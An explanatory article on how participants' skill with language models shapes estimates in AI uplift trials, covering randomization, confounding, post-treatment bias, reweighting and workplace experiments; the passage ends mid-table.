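# Participants' skill at using language models and its effect on estimates of AI uplift

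## What uplift trials measure and where the user's skill enters

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group gets a language model (software such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers written requests), and the other works with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Much of the interest in these trials comes from concern about misuse. Companies and governments want to know, for instance, whether a model would help an untrained person do dangerous work in biology or break into computer systems. Other researchers use the same design to study programming, legal work or teaching. Uplift depends on both the model and the participants' skill at using it.

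The word "uplift" misleadingly suggests an improvement. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of these studies, call the term a misnomer because AI access does not always raise performance. Their example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025, as Becker, Rush and colleagues recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or nil. It also notes that organizations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors, while OpenAI has applied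 it to the change from one model version to the next. The safest definition is a neutral one, in which uplift is the change in people's performance, up or down, that access to an AI system causes compared with a stated alternative.

### The parts of a trial

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners fix a broken computer script. The team recruits 200 adults who have never programmed and gives each of them the same script and one hour to fix it. It randomly assigns 100 people to the AI arm, which can use the chatbot and the web, and 100 to the control arm, which can use only a search engine and ordinary websites. The outcome is whether the script gives the right answer at the end of the hour. If 60 people succeed in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm, the team estimates that the average treatment effect, meaning the average difference that chatbot access made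 across everyone in the trial, is 20 percentage points.

Random assignment lets the team attribute that difference to the chatbot. If people picked their own arm, keen users of technology would probably pick the chatbot, and they might have fixed more scripts with any tool. A trait that influences both who gets the treatment and how they do is a confounder. Random assignment makes the arms similar in skill, patience and schooling only on average, and in a small trial chance can put most of the practised users in one arm. A careful team therefore reports a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with its data. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

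An average can hide large differences, since the chatbot may help some people enormously and others not at all. When the size of the effect varies with a trait such as prior practice, statisticians call that trait an effect modifier. Some participants in the AI arm may also never use the chatbot. If the team keeps them in the comparison, it measures the effect of offering access, known as the intent-to-treat effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting this separately from the effect among people who took up the offer. Unlike a drug trial with dummy pills, an uplift trial can't hide from participants whether they have the chatbot, so the result also includes any effect their expectations of AI have on their work.

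An uplift estimate depends heavily on what the control group uses in place of the AI being tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, describes the common control arm as basic internet access without AI, which some teams specify as 2023-level online resources. This is getting harder to arrange because search engines now build AI into their results and participants can open a chatbot at home. Some teams give the control arm human experts or other software instead. The control arm can also use another model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The task was to make a script for training AI models run faster, and people with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours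 to reach the level that people with the older one reached in eight. That 1.8-fold speed-up compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either would help someone who had no AI before.

### Participants, novices and decisions about release

Participants in a trial usually stand in for the target population, the people whom the conclusion should describe. A team worried about bioterrorism, for example, recruits students, professionals or its own colleagues, and has to argue that they resemble potential terrorists in the ways that matter. McCaslin and colleagues warn that convenient groups may not be representative, because employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many plausible attackers, and people with security clearances may know far more about the field.

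Many misuse trials seek novices, meaning participants with little knowledge of the task's field, and each team sets its own rule for who qualifies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of a laboratory trial by the organization Active Site, used a 30-point survey of biology experience, on which 84 per cent of participants scored 10 or less. A rule based on biology experience does not restrict how skilled participants can be with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) classified every participant as a biology novice based on self-reported background, yet some had experience of testing language models and of prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests so that a model answers well.

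Developers and governments want evidence from uplift trials because a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers on its own, gives little idea of what somebody could do with the model's help. More and more rules also depend on some kind of evaluation. Paskov and colleagues list the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Developers have also written policies that tie their precautions to test results. Uplift trials can help inform these decisions, and both companies and public laboratories run them. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, for example, funded the study behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), and OpenAI provided model access.

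A company can also release a model with added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A company relying on too low an estimate of uplift could leave out such safeguards, while too high an estimate could keep a useful tool from people who would do good with it.

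### What AI proficiency is

AI proficiency is skill at getting useful work out of a language model. It includes prompting, following up, checking answers and knowing the tool's features. Much of the literature uses the broader term "AI literacy". *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) quotes Long and Magerko's definition, which covers evaluating AI critically, collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home and at work. Other frameworks add ethics. *Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (2025) cites a framework that divides generative AI literacy into choosing tools and designing prompts, understanding the interaction, interpreting output, and being aware of social effects.

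Practical skill matters most in an uplift trial, and people can have it without knowing the theory. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use, points out that a person may be disciplined about verifying a model's output without having detailed technical knowledge. Another may handle an AI agent safely by following a familiar routine, but be unable to explain how the model is built.

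Proficiency is also distinct from three other things that raise people's scores. Domain knowledge is what a person knows about the task itself, which a veteran programmer may have without ever having used a chatbot. General reasoning ability helps someone follow an explanation or notice a contradiction, whatever the source. Motivation is how hard someone tries, and McCaslin and colleagues note that pay and bonuses may change performance dramatically. As a rough test, all three would also help a person in the control arm, whereas AI proficiency would help little without a model to use. The boundaries blur in practice, since people who know the subject can more easily spot a wrong answer.

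### One failing script, two users

Ruth and Tom are two imaginary participants in the AI arm of the script trial. They are equally bright, are paid the same, and have never programmed. Ruth has hardly used a chatbot, while Tom uses one most days for letters and travel plans. Their script should read a file of a club's payments and print the year's total, but it stops with an error message. Large amounts in the file contain a comma, as in 1,250.00, and the script cannot turn text containing a comma into a number.

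Ruth uses whichever model opens first. She types that her script does not work and asks how to fix it. The chatbot lists common causes, such as a file in the wrong folder or a missing component, and she spends twenty minutes checking them without success. Then she pastes in the last line of the error message. The chatbot, which has not seen the script or the file, suggests a few lines of code that skip any entry that causes an error. Ruth manages to insert them, the script prints a total, and she stops, relieved. The total is wrong because the script now leaves out every payment of a thousand or more. The researchers record her attempt as a failure, though she might well tell them that the chatbot had solved her problem.

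Tom begins by switching from the quick default model to a stronger one. He knows from experience that he can change models, and he has seen the difference on hard questions. Real users do something similar. Anthropic (2026) found in its Economic Index report on learning curves that paying Claude users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. In a trial that fixes the model in advance, participants can't make this choice.

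Next, Tom gives the model context by pasting in the whole script and the full error message, explaining what the script should do, and mentioning that he has never programmed. This is prompting fluency, which not everyone starts with. According to *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), teachers without instruction in prompting tend to write broad, unstructured requests, which limit the quality of the responses. Tom also uploads the payments file, because he knows that he can. Practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted said that participants in laboratory studies may not realize they can upload pictures of their experiments for help with troubleshooting. With the script, error message and file in the conversation, the model's reply identifies the comma straight away.

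The corrected script gets further and then stops at a payment with no amount entered. Persistence matters here. Ruth might have concluded from a second error that the chatbot couldn't do the job. Tom has seen second attempts succeed before, so he pastes in the new message and asks why the first fix worked and what else in the file could cause trouble. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), an analysis of 9,830 conversations with Claude, suggests that such habits go together. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context, in conversations where they built on earlier answers. This is only a correlation, and a hard task could prompt all of these behaviours.

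When Tom finally gets a total, he opens the file in a spreadsheet, adds up the column and compares. Checking within the chat itself seems to be uncommon. In *The AI Fluency Index*, users checked facts in 8.7 per cent of conversations and challenged faulty reasoning in 15.8 per cent. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations that produced things like code or documents. Chat records would not show checks made elsewhere, though, such as Tom's spreadsheet or any tests those users ran on their code.

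Tom stopped because the two totals agreed, whereas Ruth stopped because the error message had gone. If the totals had differed, Tom would have carried on, perhaps in a fresh conversation or with a web search. Persistence without that judgement can be a waste, since a participant can spend the whole hour prompting a chatbot that is taking the wrong approach. McCaslin and colleagues heard more often that people underuse AI, but some interviewees had also seen people in the AI arm forget that they could still use the internet. A bonus might have kept Ruth working for the rest of the hour, but it would not have taught her that a script can run without errors and still be wrong.

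Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing conversations within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 with further controls. Claude itself judged which conversations were successful. People who found Claude useless had presumably stopped using it within six months, so part of the gap may reflect who kept using it rather than the effect of practice.

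### Weak model or weak users

In the trial with 200 beginners, suppose that 40 of the 100 people in the control arm succeed. If the AI arm consists of people like Ruth, perhaps 45 succeed, and the measured uplift is 5 percentage points. If it consists of people like Tom, perhaps 80 succeed with the same model, and the uplift is 40 points. A team that saw only the 5-point result could not tell whether the chatbot was bad at mending scripts or the participants were bad at using it, because people like Tom might get the same result with a weaker model. A team that saw only the 40-point result might expect the same uplift for the general public, unaware that its participants were unusually practised users. Neither team could detect the difference in skill from the control arm, because Ruth and Tom do about equally well with a search engine.

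If a trial finds little uplift because the model was weak, the next release is the thing to watch, but if the participants were unskilled at using it, uplift can grow without any change to the model. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same question after six months of learning. Another complained that studies conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would do some years after a model's launch. The right choice of participants therefore depends on what the team wants to know. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed wanted participants with AI training or existing familiarity for tests of the most that a model could enable. Untrained people are the better sample for forecasting what ordinary beginners will do next month.

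Low uplift in a trial can result from both wrong advice by the models and poor prompting by the participants. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the low uplift in the Active Site trial to wrong advice from the mid-2025 models. They also found that those models handled poorly written requests much worse than 2026 models do, so poor prompting hurts a user's results more with some models than with others. High uplift doesn't prove that participants used the model well either. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gained a great deal from AI access, but the models often scored even higher on their own.

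## When skill biases an estimate and when it changes what the estimate means

To know how much the chatbot helped Ruth, the researchers would need to compare her result with the one she would have had in the same hour without it, and they can't observe both. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes. They write Y(1) for a person's result with the AI and Y(0) for the result without it, a notation that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces to Neyman in 1923. The AI's effect on that person is Y(1) minus Y(0). If a working script counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the effect is 1 for somebody who succeeds only with the chatbot, 0 for somebody who gets the same result either way, and −1 for somebody who succeeds only without it. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect, even though no trial can measure the effect for one person.

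The notation depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person's result doesn't depend on who else has the chatbot, which would be false if Tom passed on its advice to a friend in the control arm. The second is that everyone in the AI arm gets the same treatment. Differences in skill don't break this assumption, because the treatment in an uplift trial is access to the chatbot. Ruth and Tom both have that access, and the different things they do with it are part of their responses. The assumption would fail if, say, the developer replaced the model halfway through the trial.

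Uplift at a given level of skill is the mean of Y(1) minus Y(0) among people with that skill. The average uplift for a whole group is the average of the uplifts at each level, weighted by the share of people at that level. Suppose a model raises success by 2 percentage points among people with low AI proficiency, 10 points among those with medium proficiency and 25 points among those with high proficiency. A team recruits mostly people with low proficiency, but many people in the population it cares about are more proficient.

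| AI proficiency | Uplift (percentage points) | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Middle | 10 | 30% | 40% |
| High | 25 | 10% | 40% |
| **Average uplift** | | **6.7 points** | **14.4 points** |

In the sample, 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 gives 6.7 points. In the population, with the same model and task, 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 25 gives 14.4. A trial that reported 6.7 would be correct about its participants, but as a forecast for the population that figure would be too low by more than half.

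### Confounder or effect modifier

Skill is an effect modifier in this example because the size of the uplift varies with it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats skill the same way. It describes a study that randomly assigns people to learn a task with either a language model or traditional materials, and tests whether the benefit varies with how well they interact with generative AI.

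*On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions. Statisticians traditionally used the word for any trait associated with both the treatment and the outcome, but controlling for some of these traits creates bias instead of removing it. VanderWeele and Shpitser's own definition relies on sets of background traits such that, among people who share them, getting the treatment is unrelated to potential outcomes. A set is minimal if dropping any trait from it would break that condition. A confounder is a trait that predates the treatment and belongs to at least one minimal set.

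Random assignment makes treatment independent of potential outcomes, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for any traits. The only minimal adjustment set is empty, and no trait counts as a confounder. AI proficiency is therefore not a confounder, however strongly it affects results and even if nobody measured it.

Practitioners often describe the problem differently. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 specialists and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. They classify differences in AI literacy as a threat to both internal validity (whether a study correctly identifies the causal effect among its own participants) and external validity (whether the effect holds for other people and settings). On external validity, they argue that an estimate may not generalize if participants' skill differs from that of the population of interest, which is what happens with 6.7 and 14.4. On internal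 validity, they write that AI literacy may be a confounder if it is "unevenly distributed or not controlled for within a study".

That second claim is too broad by the strict definition. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized trials with at least two arms, and in a sound randomized trial, neither a wide range of skill nor a failure to control for it produces confounding. The claim holds when skill differs between the arms for reasons other than chance. Paskov and colleagues describe their classification as a heuristic, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is closer to the strict view, since it discusses the difference between AI-naive and AI-literate users under external validity. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To get from 6.7 to 14.4, the team needs different participants or different weights, and a better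 comparison between the arms would not help.

### Chance imbalance

Random assignment can still leave one arm with more of the practised users. Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, recounts the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's example of a coin toss that decides which of two patients gets the treatment. If the two were Ruth and Tom, and the toss decided who got the chatbot, nobody could tell whether the difference in their results came from the chatbot or the person.

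The problem shrinks as trials grow. If each arm has n people and each person has a trait with probability p, Saint-Mont gives the variance of the difference between the arms in the number of people with the trait as 2np(1 − p). If half of all participants are practised users and each arm has 100 people, the standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7 people. Chu, Walter and colleagues (2012) simulated the same situation in *Assessment and Implication of Prognostic Imbalance in Randomized Controlled Trials*. For a trait that half of the people have, the chance of a gap of at least 5 percentage points between the arms was 67 per cent with 25 people per arm, 42 per cent with 125, and about 2 per cent with 1,000.

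The more skill matters, the more this distorts an uplift estimate. In the script trial, where 40 per cent of people succeed without the chatbot, the uplift is 5 points for people like Ruth and 40 for practised users like Tom, so the average for an even mixture is 22.5. Suppose the trial has only 20 participants, ten of each kind, and randomly assigns ten people to each arm. About 18 per cent of random splits put at least seven of the ten practised users in the same arm. If seven are in the AI arm, its expected success rate is 69.5 per cent and the trial will tend to show an uplift of 29.5 points. If only three are in the AI arm, the trial will tend to show an uplift of 15.5 points.

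In a trial with 200 participants, having 55 practised users in the AI arm and 45 in the control arm would shift the expected result by less than 2 points. The standard error of the estimate, which reflects all the chance variation in who succeeds, is about 7 points, so chance imbalance in skill is a minor part of the uncertainty.

Statisticians disagree about what to call a chance imbalance between groups. Saint-Mont calls it "random confounding" and considers it the rule in small and medium-sized samples. By contrast, *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* advises reviewers at Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, not to treat an imbalance as bias unless it is so extreme that the randomization itself must have gone wrong. According to *Ideal vs. real*, a review of how trials handle background traits, the expected imbalance is zero, though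 no single trial is perfectly balanced.

If a coin flip gives Tom the chatbot, the expected difference between him and Ruth is 40 points. If it gives Ruth the chatbot, the expected difference is 5. The average is 22.5, so the procedure is unbiased, although each possible trial gives an estimate that is far off. An ordinary confidence interval already accounts for this kind of chance imbalance. But a team that measured skill beforehand, and sees that seven of its ten practised users landed in the AI arm, should adjust for it by comparing people within each skill level and combining the results. Stratifying the randomization by skill would prevent the imbalance.

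An odds ratio for a whole sample can also differ from the odds ratio within each group in it. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Suppose general reasoning ability helps people with or without AI, and a chatbot raises success from 20 to 50 per cent among weaker reasoners and from 50 to 80 per cent among stronger ones. The odds are four times as high with the chatbot in each group. In an even mixture of the two groups, success rises from 35 to 65 per cent, and the odds are only about 3.4 times as high, although the difference is 30 percentage points throughout. This shift resembles confounding, but VanderWeele and Shpitser point out that it can occur without any. In Chu and colleagues' simulations, leaving out a strong predictor made a real effect look smaller, and larger samples did not fix this.

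### How skill becomes a confounder

Suppose the researchers had let 200 beginners, half like Ruth and half like Tom, choose whether to use the chatbot. Eighty of the practised users choose it, but only 20 of the others do. Chatbot users succeed 73 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the rest, so the chatbot seems to add 33 points when the true average effect is 22.5. Here skill is a confounder in the strict sense. If the researchers had measured skill, they could compare chatbot users with non-users at each level of it, find differences of 5 and 40 points, and average them to recover 22.5. They would also need to measure and adjust for anything else that influenced both the choice and the result.

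*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a more extreme example, a simulation of 500 patients in which a treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. When a "perfect doctor" knows each patient's effect and treats only those whom the treatment won't harm, treated patients score 2.17 higher than the others. The difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect, if the doctor tosses a coin instead. People who have learned from experience whether chatbots work for them choose somewhat like the perfect doctor.

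Anthropic's comparison of longer-standing with newer Claude users has a related weakness. It is meant to test whether experience makes people more successful, but users chose when to sign up. Those who had been members for at least six months were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be different kinds of people, such as programmers. Comparing conversations about the same narrow task removes only part of that difference.

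Comparisons between trials can mislead even when each trial is properly randomized. Suppose a trial in 2025 has one practised user for every four unpractised ones, and a trial of a newer model in 2026 has three for every two. If both models gave practised users an uplift of 40 points and unpractised users an uplift of 5, the measured uplift would still rise from 12 points to 26, because the second trial's participants were more skilled. One of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed raised a similar problem with repeating a study on the same group six months later, when its members would be more familiar with language models. Randomly assigning people to the older or newer model within one trial avoids this problem.

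METR met this difficulty and several others when it repeated its study of open-source programmers in an experiment that began in August 2025. Each programmer listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The original study, in early 2025, had estimated that AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who returned from that study (confidence interval from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer) and by 4 per cent for 47 new recruits (from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer). Better tools may not account for the whole change, because the returning programmers had presumably also gained practice and the people in the study were no longer a fair sample. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of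 those surveyed said that they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour. It thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of how much.

METR calls the refusals and the held-back tasks selection effects. Both happened before the random assignment, so they changed which people and tasks the estimate describes but didn't bias the comparison between AI and no-AI tasks. Unfinished tasks, which METR lists separately among problems it judged less severe, can bias that comparison because programmers abandoned them after the assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the recorded no-AI times were too short and AI looked less useful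 than it was. Programmers who are keener on AI are probably also more skilled with it, though keenness isn't a direct measure of skill.

Dropout can also push an estimate upwards. In the script trial with equal numbers of practised and unpractised users, half of the unpractised users in the AI arm might get frustrated and leave. If the team counts only those who stay, the AI arm's success rate is about 68 per cent and the uplift seems to be 28 points instead of 22.5.

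Comparing heavy with light users inside the AI arm discards the benefit of randomization. Participants who send many messages may be more practised, more determined or having more difficulty, and any of these could affect whether they succeed. Randomization determined who had access to the chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it. A difference between heavy and light users therefore doesn't show what would happen if light users sent more messages. The same limitation applies to the token counts (a measure of the amount of text exchanged) from the Active Site trial.

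### Why adjusting for behaviour during the trial can backfire

An analyst who accounts for skill by adjusting for the number of prompts participants sent, or how long they persisted, is adjusting for post-treatment variables. These arise after assignment, so the treatment may have changed them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that adjusting for such variables is almost always a bad idea. One reason is that they may be part of how the treatment works. If a chatbot helps partly by getting people to persist, comparing only people who persisted equally leaves out that benefit.

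The other reason is less obvious and can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and anyone who gives up early fails. In each arm, 40 people would work for the full hour with or without the chatbot, and 60 per cent of them succeed without it and 70 per cent with it. Another 40 would keep going only if they had the chatbot, and 30 per cent of them succeed with it. The last 20 would give up either way. The AI arm has 28 + 12 = 40 successes and the control arm has 24, so the uplift is 16 percentage points.

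An analyst might adjust for persistence by comparing only the people who worked for the full hour. In the AI arm, 40 of these 80 people succeeded (50 per cent), compared with 24 of 40 in the control arm (60 per cent). The chatbot appears to reduce success by 10 percentage points, although it lowered nobody's chances. The difference arises because the AI group includes 40 weaker participants whose counterparts in the control arm stopped early.

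*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a medical example with the same structure. If a treatment keeps weak patients alive, the survivors in the treated arm are weaker on average, so comparing survivors between arms makes the treatment look worse than it is. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* describes an example where aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Among patients who develop kidney failure, the probability of a heart attack still differs by 0.06 between the arms.

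A valid analysis would include only the people who would have persisted in either arm and compare their success rates in the two arms, 70 and 60 per cent. Statisticians call this principal stratification. But nobody can tell which 40 of the 80 people who persisted in the AI arm belong to that group. They might account for all 40 successes there or for none, so their success rate with the chatbot could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and a bigger trial wouldn't narrow that range. Stronger assumptions can narrow it, but the data can't confirm them.

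Measuring skill before the trial avoids this problem, but the measurement can itself change how participants use the chatbot. A test of prompting might remind them to upload a file, for instance. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off for survey experiments. It considers measuring a trait before the treatment, after it, or at a moment chosen at random for each person, and derives limits on how far each source of bias could distort the result. In an uplift trial, asking about AI use some days beforehand would probably weaken any such effect.

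### Three questions an estimate may answer

Researchers disagree about whether differences in skill are a nuisance, in large part because they are asking different questions. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar choice about participants' expectations of AI, where researchers can either control for those expectations or treat them as part of realistic use. With skill, researchers have a third option, which is to raise it.

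A developer comparing two models wants to know which helps users more, and differences between users can distort the comparison. The developer can reasonably treat skill as noise, by giving both models to similar people or by adjusting for skill measured beforehand. This works less well if the models suit different users. Suppose a rival to the model in the table is easier to use but less powerful, with uplifts of 8, 12 and 16 points for users of low, middle and high skill. The rival's average uplift is higher in the sample (10 points against 6.7) but lower in the population with more practised users (12.8 against 14.4). Neither model is better for everyone, so the developer has to decide which users the comparison should represent.

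A government that wants to predict the effect of a model's public release next month should test participants similar in skill to the target population, without training them. Clumsy prompts and giving up early will be part of real use, so a trial that trained people to avoid them would overstate the effect. For the population in the example, the effect is 14.4 points.

A safety team may need to know how much the model could help people once they have had time to learn to use it. In the example, that uplift would be closer to 25 points. A team can estimate it by training participants or recruiting experienced users. The result is a poor guide to uplift next month, and even 25 points may be too low if people eventually become more skilled than anyone in the trial.

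The remedies the interviewees proposed therefore aren't interchangeable. They included selecting participants by proficiency, giving everyone introductory training, stratifying the randomization and controlling for skill in the analysis. Selection and training change whose uplift the trial measures. Stratification makes the estimate more precise without changing the mix of skill, and controlling for skill measured beforehand can do the same. The template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would make the choice clear, because researchers state the population, the task, the form of AI access, the alternative it is compared with and the period along with the estimated effect. For uplift trials, the description of the population should include how well its members use AI.

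### Reweighting to a target population

A team that has recruited the wrong mix of skill levels can sometimes correct its estimate without collecting new data. It estimates uplift separately at each skill level, then averages the results using the target population's shares instead of the sample's. In the example, this gives each low-skilled participant a weight of 1/3, each medium-skilled participant 4/3, and each highly skilled participant 4, which raises the estimate from 6.7 to 14.4 points.

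The correction requires average uplift at each skill level to be the same in the sample and the population. If the highly skilled participants are all students and the highly skilled people in the population are mostly engineers, matching on AI proficiency may not be enough. The team also needs to know how skill is distributed in the population, which is hard to measure. *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizabillity and transportability analyses* (2022) shows that bias can arise when researchers sample the target population according to whether people already receive the treatment. For example, a team that took its skill shares from the records of current chatbot users would miss everyone who had never tried one.

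Reweighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on very few people. In a trial with 200 participants, the highly skilled tenth is 20 people, perhaps ten in each arm. If about 40 per cent of them succeed without the model and 65 per cent with it, their uplift is about 25 points, with a standard error of about 22 points. That imprecise figure then has a 40 per cent weight in the new average.

When the sample has no highly skilled users, the team has nobody in that group to give extra weight to. It can drop the group and reweight the other two, which gives about 7.3 points, but that estimate describes a population without highly skilled users. Alternatively, it can guess the missing group's uplift. The low and middle groups contribute 4.4 points to the population average, and the missing group adds 0.4 times its own uplift. The average would be 4.4 points if highly skilled users gained nothing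 and 24.4 if they gained 50 points. The team could assume that uplift keeps rising with skill as it does from the low group to the middle one, but its trial would not test that assumption.

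## How gains vary between users in workplace experiments

In many workplace experiments, the least skilled workers gain the most from AI. Most of these experiments sort workers by skill at the job, such as how quickly a support agent solves customers' problems. Few sort them by skill at using AI, so the pattern may not show how uplift varies with that skill.

Ruth and Tom have the same job skill, since neither has ever programmed. An experiment that grouped participants by programming ability would put them together and average their uplifts of 5 and 40 points. A veteran programmer who had never used a chatbot would be in the top group for job skill but the bottom group for AI skill. The two kinds of skill can also be correlated. If new employees use chatbots at home more than older colleagues do, a large gain among new employees may come partly from that practice, and a comparison by length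 of service would not reveal that effect.

### Skill at the job

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells software to small businesses. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

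Access to the AI assistant was randomized only in a pilot with about 50 agents. Otherwise, managers chose who got it and when, and the agents they chose were already solving more problems per hour than those who never got it (2.0 against 1.7). Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's output after getting the assistant with the change among agents who did not have it at the time. They estimated that the assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15 per cent. A cruder comparison, which did not adjust for agents' time in the job or for lasting differences between them, gave 24 per cent.

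Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the assistant was introduced. The bottom fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour with it. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents with less than a month in the job gained the most, while those with more than a year solved no more problems per hour than before. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it.

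The timing of this study helps to separate the effect of job skill from that of skill at using chatbots. Hardly any of these agents could have practised with chatbots beforehand, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. The assistant also offered suggestions without being asked, so differences in prompting ability could matter little.

More recent experiments have found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave randomly chosen support agents an assistant that suggested text. Those agents finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, and ratings rose more for agents whom customers had previously rated poorly. Cruces, Fernández Meijide, Galiani and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared people by education instead. They recruited 1,174 adults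 aged 25 to 45 outside any company, because firms tend to hire people with similar schooling. Participants at every level of education did better on a business problem with an AI assistant, but the less educated gained substantially more.

Cruces and colleagues also conclude that education affected how effectively people used the AI. Less educated people could use it less well and still gain more, because a person's gain also depends on how well they would have done alone. Someone whose score rises from 30 alone to 60 with AI gains twice as much as someone whose score rises from 60 to 75, but still ends with a lower score. Larger gains among weaker workers therefore don't show that AI skill is unimportant.

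### Following the AI's suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents followed the assistant's suggestions 38 per cent of the time on average. They divided agents into fifths by how many suggestions each followed in their first month. The fifth who followed the fewest solved 10 per cent more problems per hour with the assistant, and the fifth who followed the most solved close to 25 per cent more.

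Agents chose how much to follow the assistant after they had received it, so the link between following its suggestions and productivity may not show the effect of using AI well. A comparison between heavy and light chatbot users within an AI arm has the same weakness. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the agents who followed more suggestions may have been more productive for other reasons, or may have been the ones the advice suited best. In their study, the agents who were most reluctant at first, following fewer than 20 per cent of suggestions, raised that rate by more than half within five months, perhaps because they had learned that the advice was worth taking.

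The most skilled agents increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as other agents, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Some of them would probably have used it better by ignoring it more often. Researchers therefore can't tell from the share of suggestions someone accepts whether that person recognizes good advice or simply accepts every suggestion.

When technical failures took the assistant offline, agents who had been using it still finished chats roughly 15 to 25 per cent faster than they had before they got it, though the estimates are noisy because failures were rare. The improvement grew with months of use, and it appeared among agents who had followed the assistant's advice closely from the start but not among those who had often ignored it. Practice with AI can therefore change how well people work without it, so recruiting experienced users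 for a trial may also change the results of its control arm.

### Consultants and a lesson in prompting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

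About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to tasks like these. The other consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Someone who only gave GPT-4 the instructions and files would get the wrong recommendation.

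| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
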